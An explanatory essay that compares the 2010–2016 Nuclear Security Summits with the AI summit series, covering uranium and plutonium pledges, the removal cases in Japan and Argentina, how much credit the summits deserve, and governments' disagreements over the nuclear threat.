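# Why summits on nuclear materials are an imperfect model for summits on frontier AI

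## What were the two summit series, and why compare them?

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, about keeping the ingredients of nuclear bombs out of terrorists' hands. The AI summits, which began in 2023, bring governments and technology companies together to discuss artificial intelligence. Both series rely on voluntary promises. Countries have a fairly good record of keeping the promises they made at the nuclear summits, and several gave up all their weapons-usable uranium. That record makes the nuclear summits an obvious model to consider when people ask why AI summits produce so little that anyone can check.

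### The material behind the nuclear summits

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent, so enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU). It fuels most power reactors, and nobody can practically make a bomb from it. At 20 percent and above, it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons normally use uranium enriched to around 90 percent, but some civilian research reactors also run on HEU, and some producers of medical isotopes irradiate it. As a result, HEU ended up at research sites in countries that had no weapons programme.

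Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed into spent fuel that is too radioactive to steal easily. A reprocessing plant can extract it chemically, and the separated plutonium is far easier to carry off. Specialists call HEU and separated plutonium "weapons-usable material." The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, puts the amount needed for one bomb at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and calls this a "significant quantity."

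Most specialists in nuclear terrorism think that getting hold of this material is the hardest step towards a terrorist bomb. Enrichment and reprocessing take large industrial plants that have taken governments years of work, and no terrorist group has anything comparable, so a group would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. With enough HEU, the remaining steps look easier, since the design of the Hiroshima bomb was simple enough that the United States used it without a full test. Sceptics reply that a group would still have to recruit skilled people, work in secret for months and deliver the weapon, and that each of these could fail. They may well be right about the overall odds, but the case for guarding the material doesn't depend on the later steps being easy, because a group can't make a bomb without it.

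### Four summits and three kinds of promise

President Barack Obama announced the series of nuclear security summits in a speech in Prague in April 2009. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, his aim was to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years". The summits covered only civilian material, not military stocks.

| Summit | Countries taking part | Output |
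|---|---|---|
| Washington, 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | Communiqué, work plan, 67 national measures from 30 countries |
| Seoul, 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | Communiqué, national pledges, the first 13 joint pledges |
| The Hague, 24–25 March 2014 | The same 53 | Communiqué, national pledges, 14 joint pledges |
| Washington, 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 (Russia stayed away) | Communiqué, national pledges, 21 joint pledges, five action plans |

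According to the official site of the Nuclear Security Summit 2016, nearly fifty heads of state attended the first summit. The Arms Control Association counts a head of state or government in 38 of the 47 delegations. Even on the lower figure, it was the largest gathering of its kind that a US president had hosted since 1945.

Each summit ended with a communiqué, which officials known as sherpas negotiated between meetings. Every one of the roughly fifty governments taking part, several of them rivals, had to accept the text, so the wording was soft. A government could accept the 2010 or 2012 communiqué without changing anything. The first encouraged countries to convert reactors from HEU to LEU "where feasible", and the second asked states "in a position to do so" to take further steps.

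National pledges avoided this problem. Diplomats called them house gifts, after the present a guest brings to a dinner. At the summit, each government announced a promise about its own conduct, which no other government had to agree to. In 2010 Ukraine promised to eliminate its HEU, half of it by the end of that year, and Norway promised 3.3 million dollars over four years to the IAEA's nuclear security fund. All 53 countries made at least one national pledge during the series, and they reported on their progress at later summits.

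The 2012 Seoul summit introduced joint pledges, known as gift baskets, in which a group of willing countries would go further on one theme than the full summit would accept. Of the 53 countries there, 48 joined at least one. Some pledges were precise. Belgium, France and the Netherlands, for instance, reaffirmed that they would convert their production of medical isotopes to processes without HEU by 2015, subject to regulators' approval, and the United States agreed to keep supplying HEU in the meantime so that hospitals would not run short of isotopes. Others required very little. In 2016, a group of 29 states agreed to take part in two workshops on cyber security. Because that also counts as one joint pledge, the rise in the number of pledges from 13 to 21 is a poor measure of progress.

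The official 2016 site describes the nuclear summits' purpose as directing high-level attention to existing nuclear security institutions and strengthening them. The organisers never meant to replace those institutions, and the last summit passed on its work through action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two partnerships of states. Forty countries also set up a contact group of officials to keep nuclear security on the agenda after the leaders stopped meeting.

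### What the AI summits are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. The core of such a system is a model, a very large collection of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights repeatedly while it processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and they hold everything the model has learned.

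Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Engineers measure this computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Each use of the finished model takes far less compute. The model's weights fit in computer files, so a copy costs almost nothing to make, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time as developers find better methods, a trend known as growing algorithmic efficiency.

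Compute and model weights are probably the most obvious AI counterparts to highly enriched uranium (HEU). Like HEU, compute is a scarce industrial input, and weights are something a thief would want. But the two are physically very different from each other, and neither behaves much like metal stored in a vault.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its safety risks. The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged those risks and agreed to work together on them.

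Seoul followed in May 2024, with a smaller programme and fewer senior guests. Leaders held a session by video link and ministers met in person. The best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen AI developers made voluntary promises about how they would handle severe risks from their own models.

The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, had a different focus. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a cabinet paper that the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) wrote in June 2025 to argue for hosting a summit, describes Paris as concentrating on uses of AI in fields such as medicine and farming, and on presenting France as a technology centre. Governments outbid one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. Guests at the nuclear summits had typically promised to give something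 up or guard it better, whereas guests in Paris promised to build more. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, list the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert assessment of the evidence on risks, alongside the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments as the series' main achievements up to Paris. They credit the meetings' format, regular schedule and ability to win concrete commitments from governments and industry. They also thought the series could no longer be improvised and needed settled rules on hosting, agenda and invitations. A few months later, it still had no formal procedure for choosing a host. According to the Swiss paper, the previous, current and next hosts worked it out among themselves.

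The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was by far the largest of the AI summits. Indian officials expected 250,000 visitors to the conference and its trade fair. According to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration. Secure and trusted AI is one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include access to AI resources, economic growth and energy efficiency. While the summit was still under way, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would produce no meaningful agreement on governance, because the platform was too crowded and had too many agendas. The article expected more from small expert or regional meetings whose solutions a large summit could later adopt.

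The two series grew differently. The nuclear summits went from 47 countries to 53 and stayed close to one subject, although the 2012 summit in Seoul added radioactive sources and, after the Fukushima accident, the overlap between security and safety. At the AI summits, 28 countries supported the first declaration and 88 countries and organisations supported the fourth, and the subject widened too. A text on sharing the benefits of AI is easier to sign than one on limiting its dangers, so the rise in signatures is weak evidence that governments have become readier to act on risk.

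### Geneva 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the delegate in charge.

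Switzerland plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, rather than heads of state or government. Albert Rösti, the minister who oversees the summit, called this a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch (2026). The cabinet paper of 2025 also cites cost, since Geneva can host a ministerial conference with its ordinary arrangements, while presidents and prime ministers would add several million francs for security and protocol. The two ministries accepted that leaders would attract more attention worldwide, and noted that Bletchley and Paris had drawn far more than Seoul.

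Members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament found this too modest. In October 2026 they called for heads of state and the chief executives of the big technology firms to come to Geneva, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) reports. In formal motions, they asked the government to work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. On 13 November the Federal Council rejected a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Six days later it said it was ready to accept the cross-party motions. It gave no reasons, and the National Council, the larger chamber, decides next, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* (2026). These motions set aims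 for the summit but would not by themselves change who attends.

It is hard to say in advance how much the ministerial format will weaken the Geneva summit. If the nuclear pledges worked because leaders attended, Geneva is giving up the feature of those summits that would be easiest to copy. The AI summits so far offer weak evidence that leaders' attendance matters less, since the low-key Seoul meeting produced more specific promises than Bletchley or Paris did. But those promises came from companies, which can sign whether or not a president attends.

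### The question

The reason to compare the two summit series is to learn what made leaders' pledges on nuclear material productive, and whether frontier AI shares it. A pledge was productive if the state did what its leader had promised, sooner or more fully than it would have without the summit. The summit's effect is the hardest part to establish, since some of the work would have gone ahead anyway. Still, the formats are similar enough for the comparison to be useful. In both series, governments meet outside any treaty, the host changes each time, and no participant can compel another to act. If the same kind of meeting gives different results, the difference probably lies in the subject or in who is able to promise what.

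Comparing the summits is a narrower matter than comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The wider debate is about whether AI could be as destructive as the bomb, whether rival powers are in an arms race, and whether the world needs an inspection agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. The Nuclear Security Summits did not settle such questions for nuclear weapons either. No state gave up a warhead there, and countries that surrendered their highly enriched uranium could keep running reactors on other fuel. The objection that AI is not a weapon has some force in the wider debate, but it matters less for the summits because they dealt with civilian material that had ordinary uses in research and medicine.

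The comparison is already part of the argument over Geneva. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of the backers of the cross-party motions, wrote in a November 2026 column for Inside IT that extreme AI risks need an international foundation like those that have long existed for nuclear energy, major banks, and dangerous chemical and biological substances. He granted that AI differs from all of these but thought it has something in common with each. The nuclear summits already had that foundation when they began. The 2010 work plan mostly asked states to ratify existing treaties, carry out a Security Council resolution already in force, and convert particular reactors to a fuel that engineers already knew how to make.

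## How did a leader's pledge lead to less nuclear material?

The most successful pledges at the nuclear summits followed a fairly routine sequence. A government knew how much weapons-usable material it had and where it was, and its leader announced at a summit that the country would get rid of it. Engineers, usually with American help, shipped the material to a country that would take it or diluted it on the spot, and the leader reported at a later summit that the job was done. A research reactor in Japan and a few kilograms of uranium in Argentina are examples of this process, though in both cases it is hard to say how much of the work the summits caused.

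### Japan's Fast Critical Assembly

The Fast Critical Assembly, at Tokai on Japan's Pacific coast, is a small reactor that started up in 1967. Physicists used it to study the cores of fast reactors, which run on neutrons that haven't been slowed down by water. It produces very little power, so its fuel never becomes dangerously radioactive. This makes the fuel easier for experimenters to handle, but also easier to steal.

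The size of the plutonium stock was public before the two leaders promised to remove it. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body that runs the reactor, put it at 331 kilograms, which is enough for about forty bombs. Britain had supplied 236 kilograms, the United States 93 and France 2, according to *United States and Japan to remove plutonium and HEU* (2014) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

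At The Hague on 24 March 2014, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and President Obama pledged to remove all the separated plutonium and HEU from the reactor. Under the White House's *Joint Statement by the Leaders of Japan and the United States* (2014), the material would go to a secure site in the United States, which would dilute the HEU for civilian use and prepare the plutonium for final disposal. In return, the United States would work with Japan on adapting the reactor for research on nuclear waste and would continue to accept spent fuel from several Japanese facilities that ran on LEU.

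The promise required Japanese physicists to give up less than it would have in the 1960s, when they believed that their experiments needed HEU and plutonium. By 2016, better technology and decades of experience allowed the reactor to continue and even expand its work without either material, according to the White House's *Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2016).

Abe repeated the promise on a visit to Washington in April 2015. On 1 April 2016, at the last summit, he and Obama announced that all the HEU and plutonium fuel had left the reactor. The *US-Japan Joint Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) describes the removal as finished "well ahead of schedule", though the 2014 pledge had contained no public date. More than 500 kilograms of material left the reactor, which must have included at least 170 kilograms of HEU. Ahram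 Online (2016) reported that the plutonium was due to go to South Carolina.

In the same announcement, Japan pledged to convert another research reactor, the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, to LEU and then send the reactor's HEU to the United States. This time the leaders added "when technically and economically feasible", a phrase also found in the summits' communiqués, and again set no date.

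### Argentina's last four kilograms

Argentina began getting rid of its HEU long before Obama's first summit. It switched its production of medical isotopes to LEU in 2002 and converted its last reactor in 2008, according to the White House's *Eliminating All Highly Enriched Uranium from Argentina*, so by then it had no further use for the material. In July 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US energy department that handles such removals, announced the return to the United States of 24 lightly irradiated fuel assemblies from a research reactor called RA-2. This was the first step in a three-part agreement (NNSA 2006). By the White House's count, more than 40 kilograms of HEU left Argentina in all. Most of it left between 2001 and 2007, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Elimination of all HEU in Argentina* (2016).

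About 4 kilograms stayed in Argentina because the American programme did not accept material of that form and composition. Argentina's atomic energy commission and the US energy department diluted it there, a process called down-blending. For example, mixing 1 kilogram of 90 percent HEU with 4 kilograms of natural uranium produces 5 kilograms at a little under 19 percent, which counts as LEU. Reversing this requires an enrichment plant.

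Argentina announced at the 2016 summit that the last of its HEU was gone. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* for Argentina, officials wrote that they had "just finally" dealt with the stock, which is the timing one would expect if the summit date mattered. But the sequence from promise to report fits Japan better than Argentina. According to the White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), Argentina pledged that year to join an anti-terrorism partnership and ratify two treaties, but made no pledge about HEU. The removal was already about nine-tenths complete by then.

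Those 4 kilograms were a fraction of what a bomb needs, but diluting them took Argentina off the list of countries with HEU, because the White House counts a country as free of HEU once it has less than 1 kilogram. That left no country in Latin America and the Caribbean on the list. Japan gave up more than a hundred times as much but stayed on the list because it still had HEU in Kyoto.

### Counting the pledges and the material

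Governments made over 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them, according to the White House fact sheet *The Nuclear Security Summits* (29 March 2016). After the last summit, the White House updated the sheet, raising the share to over three-quarters and adding almost 90 new pledges from 2016.

Researchers at two American non-governmental organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, checked the 2010 pledges, mainly against public documents. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) found that governments had completed about 80 percent by February 2012. In a second report, also called *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) found that over 90 percent had been completed by the time of the Seoul summit, perhaps because more governments had reported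 by 2016. The number of pledges is also uncertain, since the 2016 report counts 60 for the first summit and the organisers of the Nuclear Security Summit claimed over 70.

The completion rate probably makes the summits look more successful than they were. Governments chose their own pledges, and some promised what they had already done. In 2010 Chile listed the removal of 18 kilograms of HEU, which it had finished that March, and Britain pledged to ratify treaties that included one it had ratified in September 2009. Other pledges were small, such as Belgium's 300,000 dollars for the IAEA's nuclear security fund. Most of these were unlikely to fail. The amount of material that moved is better evidence of the summits' effect.

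The number of states holding weapons-usable material fell from 32 when the summits began in April 2010 to 22 by April 2016, according to *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (Davenport 2016). Loukianova, writing in mid-2015, gives 25 in *Improving Nuclear Security*, and Cann and colleagues, who counted to the end of that year, give 24.

Obama's own figure is harder to reconcile with these figures. At his closing press conference, he said that fourteen nations and Taiwan had rid themselves of all their HEU and plutonium (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2016), but a fall from 32 to 22 is only ten. The starting date probably explains much of the difference. Obama's fourteen include Chile, which had given up all its material a month before the first summit, and the administration generally counted its progress from the Prague speech of April 2009.

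The US State Department's *The 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) is the most complete source on the weight of material. This fact sheet gives four totals and also expresses each as a number of bombs. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Material eliminated since April 2009 | Tonnes | Number of bombs | Kilograms per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium from other countries | over 3.8 | over 150 | 25 |
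| Surplus American HEU | over 29 | over 1,100 | 26 |
| Russian HEU from weapons, under a purchase deal | about 138 | over 5,500 | 25 |
| Other Russian HEU, with American support | over 5.8 | over 230 | 25 |

The first row is the total that officials usually quoted for the summits. In every row the bomb count looks like the weight divided by 25 kilograms, the IAEA's amount for HEU, so it adds no information beyond the weight and is only a rough guide to the danger. The IAEA's amount counts only the uranium-235, so the bomb count can be too high for civilian HEU, which can contain much less uranium-235 than weapons material does. For example, an institute in Kharkiv may have had 30 to 40 kilograms of scrap at enrichments between 20 and 36 percent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). The count is too low for plutonium,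 since Japan's 331 kilograms make 13 bombs at 25 kilograms each but 41 at the IAEA's 8 kilograms.

Cann and colleagues give a much lower total, just over 1,500 kilograms. They counted from April 2010 to January 2016, which leaves out both the year after Prague and the announcement about Tokai. It is unclear whether this accounts for the whole 2.3-tonne gap, because the State Department gave no breakdown by country.

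The 3.8-tonne figure also excludes work that made material safer without removing it. By November 2010, American and Kazakh specialists had moved spent fuel from the closed BN-350 reactor to a guarded store in eastern Kazakhstan. The fuel contained more than ten tonnes of HEU and three tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, according to a 2012 report by Cann and colleagues. Kazakhstan had listed this project among its 2010 pledges.

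### How much credit do the summits deserve?

Some of the 3.8 tonnes cannot be due to the summits, because the count starts a year before the first one. In the same years, the Russian purchase deal eliminated about 36 times as much. Under that 1993 agreement, Russia diluted uranium from its nuclear weapons and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. (Obama gave the same figures, 138 tons and 5,500 weapons, for surplus American uranium. The State Department's attribution to the Russian deal is more plausible for this period, since that deal ran at about 30 tonnes a year until it ended in 2013.) The 3.8 tonnes is also only about 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, most of which was in military stocks that the summits did not cover.

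Removals from third countries also began before the summits. The United States and the Soviet Union had spread HEU by selling research reactors abroad, and from the 1990s they worked together to get it back. Loukianova recounts that more than fifty states held over a kilogram of weapons-usable material in the early 1990s, and that sixteen of them, plus Taiwan, cleared out their stocks between 1992 and 2009. In 2004 the NNSA set up the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which converted reactors and removed their fuel. Loukianova calls it the "muscle" behind Obama's four-year goal.

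Before the summits, about one country a year got rid of its weapons-usable material. During them, ten did so in six years, or about 1.7 a year. At the old pace, six would have finished in that time. By this crude estimate, the summits might account for about four. The true number could be lower, because the American programme was well established by 2010 and had projects under way that would have finished anyway. It could also be higher if the easier countries had already finished before the summits.

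Individual cases suggest the same. The best-known pledge of 2010 was Ukraine's promise to remove all its HEU by the next summit, a goal that the United States had pursued for ten years, according to Courthouse News. Ukraine's security council approved the removal on 6 April 2010, six days before the summit opened, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. But Ukraine also had another inducement, because in 2011 the United States signed an agreement to provide help worth more than 60 million dollars, including reactor conversions and a new research facility. Ukraine's last HEU left for Russia in 2012. Japan's plan to remove the plutonium became public in January 2014, two months before Abe and Obama announced it at the summit, and their announcement added the HEU.

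The White House conceded in its March 2016 fact sheet that it "would be an overstatement" to credit the pledges to the summits alone. The updated version omits that sentence but keeps the claim that the progress would "almost certainly not all" have happened without them. That claim seems about right. Cann and colleagues similarly describe the removals as long-held goals that the summits accelerated and that leaders then used as headline announcements. Acceleration can matter a lot. Ukraine was free of HEU two years before Russia seized Crimea, and a slower programme might have left the material there during a war.

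Leaders' attention was probably the summits' most important addition. The removal programmes had money and engineers, but they needed foreign governments' consent, and presidents rarely deal with research reactors. According to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gary Samore, who led the American preparations for the first summit, and other former officials wanted to put the subject on leaders' agendas so that their bureaucracies would act on it. The analysis adds that Obama was popular in his early years in office, and that states with little previous interest in nuclear security were eager to be photographed with him and offered commitments such as eliminating their HEU.

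The next summit then served as a deadline, because leaders would meet the same people again in two years and didn't want to look weak on security. At Seoul in 2012, six countries said they would return highly enriched uranium (HEU) to the countries that had supplied it, and some of them aimed to finish by the end of 2013, according to the Arms Control Association. By March 2014, two of the six, the Czech Republic and Hungary, had joined a statement by twelve leaders marking the removal of all HEU from their countries.

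Public reporting was the weakest of the summits' additions, but it still helped. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a proposed template for progress reports and objected to any requirement to report on non-binding promises. But more than 90 percent of them submitted reports in 2012 and 2014, and only one of the 53, Egypt, submitted none in either year. The reports varied in quality, and no inspector checked them. However, the removal of nuclear material is easier to verify than most promises, because the country that receives the material knows what arrived.

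The summits made nuclear security depend on relations between leaders, so it suffered when those relations worsened. Russia ended its nuclear security cooperation with the United States after they fell out over Ukraine in 2014, and stayed away from the last summit. But removals continued after the summits ended. Indonesia and Poland still had HEU when the leaders left Washington in April 2016, and both were free of it by the end of the year, according to the NNSA's review of 2016. They evidently didn't need another summit to finish the job, since most of the work was already done.

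### Six conditions

Several features of the material and its owners made these pledges easier to make and keep. We can ask whether each feature also holds for frontier AI.

1. *Governments agree on the harm.* All 47 states at the 2010 summit accepted that nuclear terrorism was among the most serious threats to international security, and that protecting nuclear material was the best defence. Otherwise Obama would have had to convince each leader that the uranium was a problem before asking them to part with it.
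2. *The object is countable.* Chile had 18 kilograms of HEU and the reactor at Tokai had 331 kilograms of plutonium. When a leader announced that the material was gone, there was a starting figure to compare with zero.
3. *The target is stable.* Material that could make a bomb in 1967 could still make one in 2016, and the line between HEU and LEU stayed at 20 percent. Ukraine's pledge of 2010 meant the same thing when it fell due in 2012.
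4. *The promiser controls the object.* State bodies held the material in both Japan and Argentina, so the government that made the announcement could also see to the removal.
5. *Giving it up is cheap.* Argentina no longer used HEU, Japan's physicists could manage without it, and the United States bore much of the expense elsewhere. Where the material was still useful, progress was slower. In 2016 European research reactors and isotope producers still needed American HEU, which the United States agreed to supply in exchange for a larger quantity of unused European HEU.
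6. *The threat comes from a third party.* The summits were about terrorists, and no terrorist had a seat at the table. Japan and Argentina did not become weaker against any other state when they gave up their material, so neither had to wait for a rival to do the same.

These conditions come mostly from pledges that worked, and a few successes can't show that each condition is necessary. The conditions are not sufficient either. Belarus, which did not take part in the summits, promised to return all its HEU to Russia before the Seoul meeting. Its government controlled the stock, which was as countable as Ukraine's, but went back on the promise in a dispute over American sanctions.

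The Russian purchase deal shows that states can reduce weapons-usable material even when some of the conditions are not met. The uranium came from the warheads of one nuclear power and went to its main rival, so each side had a stake in what the other did. The two governments made up for this with a binding contract, payments over twenty years and American experts who confirmed the dilution. Summit pledges had no such contract and relied much more on the material being easy for governments to give up.

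## Did governments agree on the danger in each case?

Governments at the nuclear summits agreed that a terrorist bomb would be a catastrophe, but they disagreed about how likely one was, whom it threatened, and whether it mattered more than the bombs that states already had. Agreement on the danger is therefore only partly right as the usual explanation for those summits' better record. Leaders in 2010 did know from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 what a nuclear explosion does, so the summits could go straight to remedies. Governments still disagree about which harms from AI are real.

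### What the leaders agreed on

In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012), leaders repeated almost word for word their 2010 statement that nuclear terrorism was one of the most challenging threats to international security. Loukianova regards this consensus as the first summit's key accomplishment. If she is right, the summits helped produce the agreement, and Obama did have to do some convincing.

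She adds that governments were much slower to agree on the threat in nuclear security than in nuclear safety, where a shared view of the danger led to rules and industry standards for preventing another Chernobyl. Nuclear theft had caused no comparable disaster. The IAEA had confirmed sixteen cases of illegal possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1993 and 2013, but no terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon or even a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

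In *Planning for Success at the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit*, Tobey (2011), who ran the NNSA's non-proliferation work until 2009, credited the first summit with a consensus that nuclear terrorism was a serious threat to all nations. But he thought leaders had reached no common assessment of that threat. A plan to give them an intelligence briefing on it collapsed because their governments' own assessments differed too much. Leaders also treated nuclear security as an important problem in general, but none would call it a problem in their own country. Obama even expressed confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security at a press conference right after the summit.

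Leaders had reasons for this reticence. Tobey points out that admitting a weakness could invite an attack, undermine support for nuclear energy or look like a personal failure. Reticence probably made agreement easier, too, since governments can more readily sign a statement about a danger if it names no country. According to *The Non-Aligned Movement and Nuclear Security* (Nayan, 2012), India accepted that the summit would not single anyone out, which puzzled Indian strategists who thought Pakistan was the most likely source of material for terrorists.

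### A Western worry

Many people outside the West thought that nuclear terrorism had little to do with them. Kassenova (2016), in *Don't Ignore the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, partly blamed campaigners, who kept asking audiences to imagine a bomb in Manhattan, London or Paris. She argued that an attack, though perhaps improbable, would damage trade far beyond the country attacked. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had studied a simulated nuclear attack on the port of Long Beach and concluded that all American ports would very likely close for a long time, and exporters everywhere would suffer.

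The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries formed as an alternative to the Cold War blocs, was more suspicious. According to Nayan, its members at first saw nuclear terrorism as a remote threat and the campaign against it as a way to disrupt developing countries' nuclear energy programmes. By 2012 the term "nuclear terrorism" still hadn't appeared in the movement's summit documents. Seventeen members took part in the 2010 nuclear summit. Together with seven states that attend the movement's meetings as observers, they made up just over half of the participants.

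Nayan nevertheless thought the movement was moving towards agreement. Its members had opposed Resolution 1540, the Security Council's 2004 demand that states keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, because they did not think the Council should legislate for everyone. They later supported it and worked with its oversight committee. He also found no participating country that had gone back on converting its reactors. He attributes the shift partly to the growing threat of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in non-Western countries. On this account, the governments changed their minds because terrorism had come closer to home, and Hiroshima could not have had the same effect.

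### The disarmament dispute

For many of the same governments, the main nuclear danger was the weapons that already existed. According to Loukianova, more than 85 percent of the world's weapons-usable material was in military programmes. Kassenova reports the resulting complaint that other states were expected to carry the burden of nuclear security while nuclear-armed states kept their own stockpiles off the agenda and made little progress on disarmament.

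For the first summit, in 2010, the sherpas argued over how to refer to military material and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. They settled on a reminder that states are responsible for the security of all their nuclear material, including what is in weapons. Before the 2012 summit, several governments pushed for stronger language on disarmament, and the negotiators did not agree on a communiqué until the final days, according to CSIS. In the agreed text, leaders reaffirmed disarmament as a shared goal.

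The 2012 text was also weaker than the previous one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2012), an American advocacy group, noticed that "we will" had become "we encourage", and blamed the need for consensus. Disarmament was probably only part of the reason, since governments had other reasons to avoid firm promises. CSIS argues that the leaders' involvement made the dispute over disarmament worse. That dispute had little effect on nuclear security while officials handled it as a technical matter, but the summits tied the two together.

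Governments still disagreed about the greatest danger when the summits ended. In Prague, Obama had called terrorists trying to get a bomb "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security". But in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on In Larger Security* (2016), sixteen participating states called the thousands of existing nuclear weapons "the greatest and most immediate risk for humanity". They wrote that nobody could strengthen nuclear security by working only on the relatively small civilian stocks.

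Argentina, Chile, Indonesia and Kazakhstan rejected Obama's ranking of nuclear dangers but got rid of or secured their material anyway, and they were among the summits' successes. So for a pledge to work, a government had to accept that badly guarded highly enriched uranium was dangerous, but it didn't have to rank that danger first.

The dispute mattered more once the summits tried to pass their work to bodies with wider membership. At a ministerial meeting on nuclear security in December 2016, countries that had not been at the summits refused to build on their conclusions, according to CSIS. Resentment at having been left out also contributed to the refusal. The Non-Aligned Movement still called nuclear disarmament its highest priority at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *NAM warns world slipping into deeper danger of nuclear weapons* (Kiva, 2026).

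### How bad, and how likely?

A government can agree that a nuclear explosion in a city would be terrible and still think it too unlikely to worry about. The political scientist John Mueller is the best-known sceptic of this kind. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he broke a terrorist bomb plot into about twenty barriers, from finding a source of uranium to delivering the weapon undetected. If the plotters have an even chance at each barrier, they get past all twenty about once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, they succeed about once in 3.5 billion.

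The result depends heavily on the odds of passing each barrier. If the plotters have a nine in ten chance at each one, they succeed about one time in eight. The barriers aren't independent, because a group skilled enough to get past the early ones is more likely to get past the rest. The group can also sometimes retry a failed step. These objections seem strong enough to rule out one in a million as a serious estimate, but they give little indication of the right number.

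Experts who worried about nuclear terrorism also lacked a firm basis for their estimates. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed analysts around the world about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. A 2005 news headline, listed in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's (2024) review of writing about the survey, gave a 70 percent chance of a "nuclear terrorist act" within a decade, but that was the survey's estimate for an attack with any such weapon, including a radiological one. The average estimate for a nuclear explosion was about 29 percent. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, got almost the same figure in 2006 from a mathematical model with inputs he described as illustrative. The decade passed without a terrorist nuclear explosion, which is some evidence against the higher estimates but cannot settle the question.

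*Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (Bunn and Harrell, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of experts from eighteen countries with weapons-usable material. Most of the experts, who answered anonymously, managed security at a nuclear site or worked for a regulator. Their answers varied widely on which kinds of attacker a nuclear site should expect. They were not asked how likely a terrorist bomb was.

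Many experts called an attack by one outsider highly credible, while the Belgian, French and Pakistani experts and one of the three Russians called it not credible at all. Some of this disagreement was over the meaning of "credible", as those who dismissed the threat tended to mean that their sites could stop a lone attacker, while those who worried tended to mean that such attackers exist. But experts also disagreed about whether attackers would have rocket-propelled grenades, explosives to get through doors, or help from someone who knew the site. The Hungarian and Kazakh experts thought almost none of the listed capabilities very credible. In general, experts from countries with recent experience of sophisticated terrorism took more threats seriously.

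Yet all but four of the experts said their country's security rules had become much more stringent over fifteen years. Most attributed the change to incidents abroad, and they usually rated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the dominant cause. The Indian expert was an exception, because India had suffered sophisticated attacks before 2001. The experts ranked international agreements well below incidents as a cause, probably because the agreements were too vague to require much.

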